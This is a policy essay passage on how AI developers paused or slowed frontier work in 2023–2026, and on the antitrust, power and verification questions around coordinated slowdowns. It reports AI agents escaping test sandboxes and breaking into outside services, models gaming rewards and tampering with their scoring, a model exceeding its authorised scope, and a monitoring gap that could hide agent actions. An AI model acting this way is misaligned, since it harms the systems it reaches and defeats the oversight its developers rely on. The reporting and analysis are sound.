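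Maas suggests that restraint is easier when a technology takes many steps to build and only the last is profitable. Mirror bacteria fit this description fairly well. Strong genetic enhancement fits it less well, because companies can sell embryo tests and perhaps disease prevention along the way, and AI fits it worst, because companies already sell each new model. AI Impacts adds that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. So a norm that one developer in a hundred ignored would be a success for nuclear power but might be useless for AI.

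## How have AI developers limited their own pace?

AI developers have never agreed on a joint halt like the one biologists observed in 1974 and 1975. Starting in 2023, they promised to hold back if their models became too dangerous, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work for days or weeks. Outsiders had little way to check these pauses, and competitors kept releasing models.

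### What a developer can limit

A developer can interrupt a training run, restrict how its own staff and software agents use a finished model, postpone the release, or release the model without its most dangerous functions. A company that postpones a release gives up revenue, but its research doesn't slow if its researchers can still use the model. Stopping training does slow research, though the company keeps its revenue if it continues to sell its existing models.

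Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes pacing within a company, which means putting safety before speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which means coordination between government and industry that others can verify. Nearly everything developers have done so far is pacing within a company.

### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. They wanted governments to impose the pause if developers couldn't arrange it quickly.

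No major developer agreed, and no government intervened. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but in November he said it was working on the model. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July and released its first model in November.

Nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4 during those six months, probably because OpenAI's competitors were still catching up and its own next model needed more time, rather than because developers were complying. Developers usually train a model months before they release it, so release dates are weak evidence of whether anyone has slowed down.

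### Promises with thresholds

Companies then began to promise conditional pauses. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

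Under such a policy, a company names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and decides which safeguards a model with that capability would need. It then tests its new models for the capability. If one has it and the safeguards aren't ready, the company has to wait. This is easier to accept than a fixed six-month halt, because a company that prepares its safeguards in time never has to stop.

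For almost three years, these policies led to extra safeguards but no known halts. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make weapons. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as "High" in cyber capability. That August, it slowed work on its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

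The companies write these policies, run the tests and can change the rules. Since 2025 OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The tests can also miss the danger. After several Claude models had broken into real computer systems, Anthropic admitted in September 2026 that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

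### Anthropic drops its pledge

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It removed this promise in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. According to the news site Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It now publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

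The newsletter Transformer headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses". One criticism is that a promise to stop is most valuable when competitors are close behind, because a company is then most tempted to continue. Leads are now so short that a promise that applies only to a company with a significant lead would rarely apply to anyone.

Supporters of the change replied that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, although it was easy to read as a binding promise. They also said that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

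Anthropic is probably right that a company achieves little by pausing alone. In Gan's model, one company slowing down does lower the risk of catastrophe, but by much less than a common rule would. A lone pause would make the world less safe, as Anthropic feared, only if losing the careful company's research and influence raised the risk by more than the pause lowered it.

### The incidents and pauses of summer 2026

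In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and four other services. Anthropic then checked its records and reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real systems. An outside tester had told the models they had no internet access but had mistakenly left them connected. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which a Claude model that had been given internet access took unauthorised actions.

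OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company stopped:

- Right after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It soon restored a limited and more secure way to execute code, and then decided case by case what else could resume.
- It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns to repeat whatever earns a high score.
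- It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while smaller runs and tests continued.
- After deciding on 7 August that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability, it required stricter security for all work on that model. On 18 August much of this work was still waiting to move to safer systems. Safety research moved first.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical, which means roughly that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give access next to people who defend computer systems.

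OpenAI told the White House that it was delaying Astra, but it had never announced a release date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was.

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also paused training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments (tasks paired with the software that scores them). Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, when Anthropic described the pause, but some environments still needed a manual review. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems in which models train.

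Fortune (2026) reported that both companies thought environments were part of the problem. A model that can get a high score by cheating may learn to cheat. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its isolated system and attacked other organisations' computers. It also tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. Repairing environments therefore seems to make models safer, although a normal training run includes far fewer bad ones.

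Anthropic had slowed down in the spring, before any of these incidents became public. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of them. In the same period it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new product features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work by early summer.

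### A second pause and a shelved release

On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped the training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, the broadest pause any frontier developer has reported. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. Some escaped from their isolated systems and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

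The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after repairing the flaws, but didn't announce this until 23 October.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for staying within scope. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, the original Astra had never tried to reach forbidden targets, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had tried 56% of the time.

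| Developer and date | What stopped | For how long | Who outside could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Changes to training environments, and most new product features | About a month for the environments | Nobody, as far as is known |
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Nobody, as far as is known |
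| Anthropic, August | Cyber tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Nobody, though it planned a METR review of the incidents |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Nobody, as far as is known |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date given | Anyone could see that it wasn't on sale |

Outsiders also had reason to doubt the repairs that these pauses were meant to allow. On 22 October, METR and the research group Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

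Competitors don't appear to have slowed down in response to each other's pauses. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic overlapped in August, but each company was dealing with its own incidents. During OpenAI's September pause, Reuters reported that Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and 9to5Google reported that Google had announced Gemini 4 Argon. Both companies must have trained these models earlier, so the releases don't show what they were training during the pause, but neither company announced that it would wait for OpenAI.

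### Calls to slow down together

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research, so that a slowdown would be possible if it became necessary. Unlike the signatories of the 2023 letter, they didn't ask anyone to stop.

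The signatories' stated reason was that every company and country is under strong pressure not to slow down alone. Some also added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity had to coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing works only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing mechanisms for pacing without waiting for the government.

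In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first but could not carry out the other two alone.

ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Musk replied "Dario is right". A Google DeepMind researcher, commenting on the July statement, said that Demis Hassabis, the company's head, had already supported having the ability to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and said that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. His position depends on each company recognizing when to wait, which Anthropic's failed audits make less plausible.

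President Trump didn't want to slow the industry down. He praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to a CNBC article republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee, none of which limits how fast they may develop AI.

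### Were outside evaluators admitted?

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety decisions, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

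CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted information. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons risks, needs approval before it publishes.

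This arrangement could make a future pause verifiable. With the access it had for its November report, METR could probably have noticed if Anthropic had claimed to stop and then continued. But the public still has to trust METR's judgement because of Anthropic's redactions, and METR has no power to make Anthropic stop.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which it announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

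- Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months. They will study whether models secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and intends to test the company's monitoring again.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
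- Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

These terms are weaker than the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

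Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's programme of embedding evaluators because it is voluntary and the partners are credible. He thinks it may satisfy the White House accord but not Altman's pledge, and that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. He also quotes Apollo's publication rules, which bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that refusal.

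Outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them what they have overlooked, but employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

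### What the talks with China produced

Amodei's third step, cooperation between countries, has mostly produced promises to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that in September Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Before the two presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they would keep competing for supremacy, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

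When Xi and Trump met on 19 November, both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Xi asked for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

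That last agreement could affect the risk of coups and accidental wars, depending on what "involved" means, but it wouldn't slow any developer down. Days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology, but such restrictions slow only the other country's developers.

### Were the pauses commercially convenient?

Sceptics think the companies gave up very little. Critics quoted by CNBC compared letting AI companies write their own rules to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, who counted 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

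Commercial interest is a good explanation for much of what happened. A company whose agents break into other companies' computers has to fix the problem whether or not it cares about the long-term risks, because it could face lawsuits and lose customers. Calling a model too dangerous for general use also advertises how capable it is. Evaluators can reassure the public while training continues, and the companies choose who evaluates them. Companies that support a coordinated slowdown give up nothing until somebody arranges one. Anthropic dropped the promise that might have required the largest sacrifice.

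The companies reply that they made real sacrifices. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. It estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Anthropic gave up product features and several weeks of some training.

OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. By a rough calculation, if it had made no progress in that time, a competitor that kept working would have gained about 5% on it if capability doubles every year, or about 21% if it doubles every three months. The actual loss was smaller because smaller runs continued during the summer pause. The monitoring might set the company back more than the pauses did. If it added 20% to the cost of everything OpenAI did with its chips, the company would need roughly six or seven weeks of growth to make up for it, at the industry's recent rate of four-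 to fivefold a year. Even so, OpenAI could expect to stay near the front.

A better test of motive than the size of the sacrifice is whether the company could have carried on without anyone noticing. Anthropic's April freeze comes closest to passing. No public scandal had forced it, and the company waited until August to explain it in detail, so publicity was probably not the aim. But some of the environments it repaired contained broken tasks, and fixing those also improves models. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI sales, but by then releasing a model that ignored its limits would have brought more lawsuits and more attention from regulators.

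Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the summer pause as a good sign. In her view, pacing means that companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they must, rather than delaying for a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view but doubts that market pressure will allow companies that time, and notes that several of OpenAI's safety leaders had recently left.

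By Toner's standard, the length of a pause matters less than whether the safeguards were ready when it ended. Developers have a poor record on this. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August after putting new security requirements in place, and 23 days later one of its models got onto the internet through a configuration error. The company stopped again, but no developer has yet paused long enough to fall clearly behind its competitors.

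## Would slowing down spread power or concentrate it?

A developer that pauses long enough for competitors to catch up loses some of its power to others. Who gains depends on who else pauses and on what the pause restricts.

### Four cases

Suppose American company A is two months ahead of American company B and six months ahead of a Chinese company, and that all three advance at the same pace unless they stop.

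If A alone stops for six months, B takes the lead and wins customers and influence from A. The Chinese company catches up with A, leaving B four months ahead of both, which is double the leader's previous margin. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's view that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is". But if A had started a year ahead of B, the same pause would have halved the gap. Stopping alone spreads power only when the careful developer is far ahead, which no company seems to be now.

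If A and B stop together, the gap between them stays at two months and everyone outside the agreement gains on them, including the developers of open-weight models. A and B save the cost of training and can keep selling their existing models. The Chinese company would catch up with A in six months if it didn't depend on American work, but it probably does. *How to pace the US frontier*, from Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to close that gap if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and use American algorithms.

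If the US government makes A and B stop while China carries on, the gap closes just as fast. The government gains power over its companies, while China catches up with the United States. AI Futures Project still favours slowing down, since the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. American companies also can't yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, so racing might give China the same capabilities. If they improved their security during a slowdown, the American lead might grow.

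Washington could also slow the countries behind it. Homeland Security News Wire reports that Amodei's plan includes strict limits on chip exports, which would help preserve the American lead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes *China Daily*'s complaint that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global".

If all states agree to slow down, the result depends on whether they limit how fast capabilities grow or how far. Halving everyone's pace stretches a six-month lead to a year, but the leader stays ahead by the same ratio. The leader has each new capability to itself for twice as long, while courts and legislatures have twice as long to prepare. If states instead cap capabilities at a fixed level, the followers keep improving until they reach it too, and the gap closes.

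AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a worldwide agreement of this kind, which the group recommends but does not predict. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), several companies in several countries would advance slowly, and Kokotajlo wants them to be open about "everything but the model weights". This openness would most help the companies that are behind, since the leaders would lose their secrets. Workers would still lose much of their bargaining power, because only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

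### Antitrust and entrenchment

American law makes it risky for A and B to stop together. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn some agreements without hearing any justification. Felstead explains that courts normally treat agreements to limit output this way, and that a joint pause looks like such an agreement. Even if a court did weigh benefits and harms, it might not accept safety as a benefit. When engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

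Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. Letting each company decide for itself whether to pause carries little legal risk. A binding agreement would work better, but its commitments, notifications and penalties would help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

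In September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action against the companies behind those products, Tom's Hardware reports. They accept that AI should slow down for safety, but allege that the companies agreed to do it in a way that makes paid subscriptions less valuable. Public support for Amodei's essay is fairly weak evidence of such an agreement, especially since the companies kept releasing models.

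Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Amodei asked for a waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits. Existing exemptions only partly protect such talks, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", in the words of a headline from Law360, a legal news service. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

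Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on how it treats newcomers. A limit that applies only to the leaders helps newcomers catch up, while expensive safety rules that apply to everyone favor large companies. If compliance costs $100 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue spends 0.2% of it, while one with $500 million spends 20%.

Companies that meet to discuss safety could also end up agreeing not to compete. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A law that set the limits would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not colluding. It would also let elected officials, rather than the leading companies, decide what newcomers have to do.

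### How much authority would a halt need?

Giving the decision to governments creates another concentration of power. The Intelligence Curse, an online essay series about rulers who no longer need people's work, argues that locking down AI, pausing it or centralising it would each put enormous power in a few hands. One of its examples is a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI for a global body that could overrule individual countries on who may train models with more than a billion parameters, a size the older model GPT-2 already exceeded.

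A lower limit on training runs means monitoring more people. A limit that affects only the largest runs requires inspectors in a few data centres. But algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year, and at that pace a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years and about two in ten. A permanent ban on a fixed level of capability would eventually require inspectors to watch small offices, or governments to restrict research on algorithms as well. The essays' objection is therefore much stronger against an indefinite ban than against a halt of two or three years.

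The essays recommend spreading AI widely and preventing disasters with better alignment, DNA screening and secure software instead of a halt. This requires less authority than a halt, but it works only if the defences are ready before dangerous models are. They also predict that a catastrophe would make governments much more willing to centralise power, so a short, limited halt that prevented one might also prevent a larger seizure of power later.

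### A single central project

Governments might instead merge the leading developers into one project. It could pause for safety tests without losing its lead to a domestic competitor, and it would have only one set of models to protect from theft. If it combined four equally capable companies without wasting effort, it would be two doublings ahead of what each could do alone, which is a six-month lead if each doubling takes three months.

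That extra lead is also dangerous, because no domestic rival could check the project. The project would be hard to hide from other countries, which might respond by starting their own or by attacking it. Exempting military work from a pause could unintentionally create a similar situation. Bostrom warns that a pause on civilian AI might push development into the armed forces, where there is less transparency and a greater risk of an AI-enabled coup.

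A project shared by several states looks safer in this respect, because each state could watch what the others did with the AI. The members would still be more powerful than everyone they left out.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Rival states might also restrain each other by threatening sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Each state watches its rivals' largest data centres. If a rival seems close to superintelligence, the others sabotage its project, starting with covert action or cyberattacks and escalating to missile strikes if necessary. Because every state expects this, none tries to build superintelligence first.

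The three think a crude version of this already exists, because the largest training runs need big, conspicuous facilities. They would make it more stable by building data centres far from cities, agreeing on which projects are acceptable and using AI to help with inspections. They would also keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists, and make more chips at home.

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, TheZvi finds the proposal interesting but doubts that it describes the present. For it to work, every state would have to believe that a rival takes superintelligence seriously, that the rival would attack, and that the attack would either succeed or lead to total war. If each belief independently had an 80% chance of being in place, all three would hold only about half the time. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly expected that nobody would go far enough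 to stop it, and superintelligence is much harder to recognise than a bomb.

He also doubts that sabotage would gain much time. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect it to cause delays of months, which matters a lot if the leader is only six months ahead. But the attacker would have to keep succeeding while AI made computer systems easier to defend. A missile strike on data centres could also start a nuclear war.

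If the threats of attack worked, they would stop any one country from dominating the others, but only countries able to carry out such attacks would have a say. They would not stop a president from using AI against his own citizens. The threats look more useful for punishing a country that breaks an agreement than as a substitute for an agreement.

### When does delay cost more lives than it saves?

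Slowing down also harms people whom better AI might have saved. About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.8% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points to save lives on balance.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts years of life instead. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept them as healthy as 20-year-olds. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone, launching now rather than never raises life expectancy when

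(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

or when x is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The same method also gives a value for waiting. With Bostrom's figures and a 20% risk, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points.

People should not accept the 97% risk. Bostrom notes that few would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once, and the best delays get longer when he accounts for this. He also counts only people alive today. Anyone who cares about future generations should be willing to wait much longer, because extinction would prevent them all from existing. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism he sees in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances.

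Waiting would harm some people more than others. The old and the sick may not live to see the benefits, and the poor have less to lose by taking the risk of going ahead. Young people who are comfortable can wait more easily.

Under many of the assumptions he considers, Bostrom finds it best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, since researchers learn most about safety from the real system. The risk of concentrated power could be greatest during that pause, because a few people would have a superhuman system that nobody else could use. The pause would therefore need outside supervision from its first day.

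### Terms that could make restraint hold

Anthropic says that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. The trigger should be something that outsiders can measure. AI Futures Project wants strict limits to begin, at the latest, when companies would rather dismiss all their human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. But companies could argue for months about whether they had reached that point, so it is safer to limit things that auditors can count:

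- Computing power. A company might have to use at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. At most 5% would remain for making AI more capable. A company that secretly did such work on the published share would pay for it alone and share the results with its competitors.
- The age of models. Companies might do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably get each model before the company could use it to build the next, which would reduce the advantage of exclusive access.
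- Estimated risk. Independent assessors might have to find that each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe stays below 1% a month.

The risk limit comes closest to what people care about, but a government could pressure the assessors to punish a company it disliked. A limit on computing power is harder to abuse because it is the same for everyone.

A monthly risk limit also allows more total risk the longer development takes. With three companies each at 1% a month, the total risk is about 42% over 18 months, close to the 40% that AI Futures Project uses as an example. If the slowdown extended development to 30 months, the total would be about 60%. Keeping it at 40% would require a monthly limit of 0.57% per company.

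Promises to slow down need to be conditional on others doing the same, so nobody has to keep waiting while a competitor cheats. This works only if inspectors notice cheating quickly. If capability doubles every three months, a cheater that escapes notice for three months becomes twice as capable as a rival that stopped. With reliable monthly checks, its advantage would be at most about 26%.

The agreement also has to specify how work resumes. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, developers restart once the model meets safety thresholds set in advance. They should not restart at full speed, because if the world's AI computing power kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about elevenfold during a two-year pause, and progress afterward could be explosive. An agreement could limit new chips or release computing power in stages for training. *AI 2040* includes a more drastic solution, in which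 the parties can destroy each other's computing power if the deal collapses.

### What can inspectors verify today?

A government can already check its own companies by putting auditors inside them, as the access that METR has at Anthropic suggests. AI Futures Project thinks the United States could require a slowdown with almost no preparation. Countries that don't trust each other have a harder task. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assess several kinds of agreement:

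| Agreement | Could states verify it in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share AI chips or knowledge of risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pool resources in a joint project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Limit what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

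The difficulty is finding out what the chips are being used for. States can detect large data centres from satellite images and power use, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considers the amount and allocation of computing power verifiable now or soon. But declared chips could be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Chips report their own power use and temperature, though the operator can forge these readings, as *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* acknowledges.

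Harack and colleagues describe a way to check computations without revealing secrets. Equipment in the data centre records a short fingerprint of all the code and data in use. The operator later brings the full data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard. Software there checks that the data matches the fingerprint and reports only whether the computation broke the rules. Some chips can already produce such fingerprints. For those that can't, inspectors could attach devices to the network cables. These might take only months to develop, whereas adding new functions to the chips would take years.

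The verification devices are still at an early stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a company that builds them, describes a pilot on one rack of chips. In a second pilot, at the startup Lucid Computing, a government-funded team tries to cheat the system and publishes the results. One aim is to prove that a set of chips is only running existing models, not training new ones. That would be enough for a simple pause, but the devices would have to cover all the data centres of two superpowers that distrust each other, not just one rack. If the United States and China agreed to a halt tomorrow, they would have to rely on inspectors and spies, or switch off most of their chips.

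### Why enhancement research is harder to monitor

GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* gives four reasons why governments can control AI through its chips. Large projects are easy to detect, governments can withhold chips, inspectors can count them, and few companies make them. Few of these reasons apply to enhancement research. A laboratory that edits embryos needs incubators, microscopes and common chemicals, which fertility clinics and university biologists also buy. It doesn't use an unusual amount of electricity, and inspectors couldn't tell from its equipment whether it is studying a disease or trying to raise intelligence.

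Testing children for enhancement would be intrusive and often useless. A child from a selected embryo has an ordinary genome that could have arisen by chance, and an edit can copy a variant that many people carry naturally. Only a very strong method would leave a clear sign, a polygenic score far above any that occurs naturally. A government would have to collect children's DNA on a large scale to find it.

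But late detection matters less for enhancement than for AI. An AI developer that cheats for a year could gain a large lead, but a country that discovered a secret enhancement programme five years after the first births would still have more than a decade before the children grew up.
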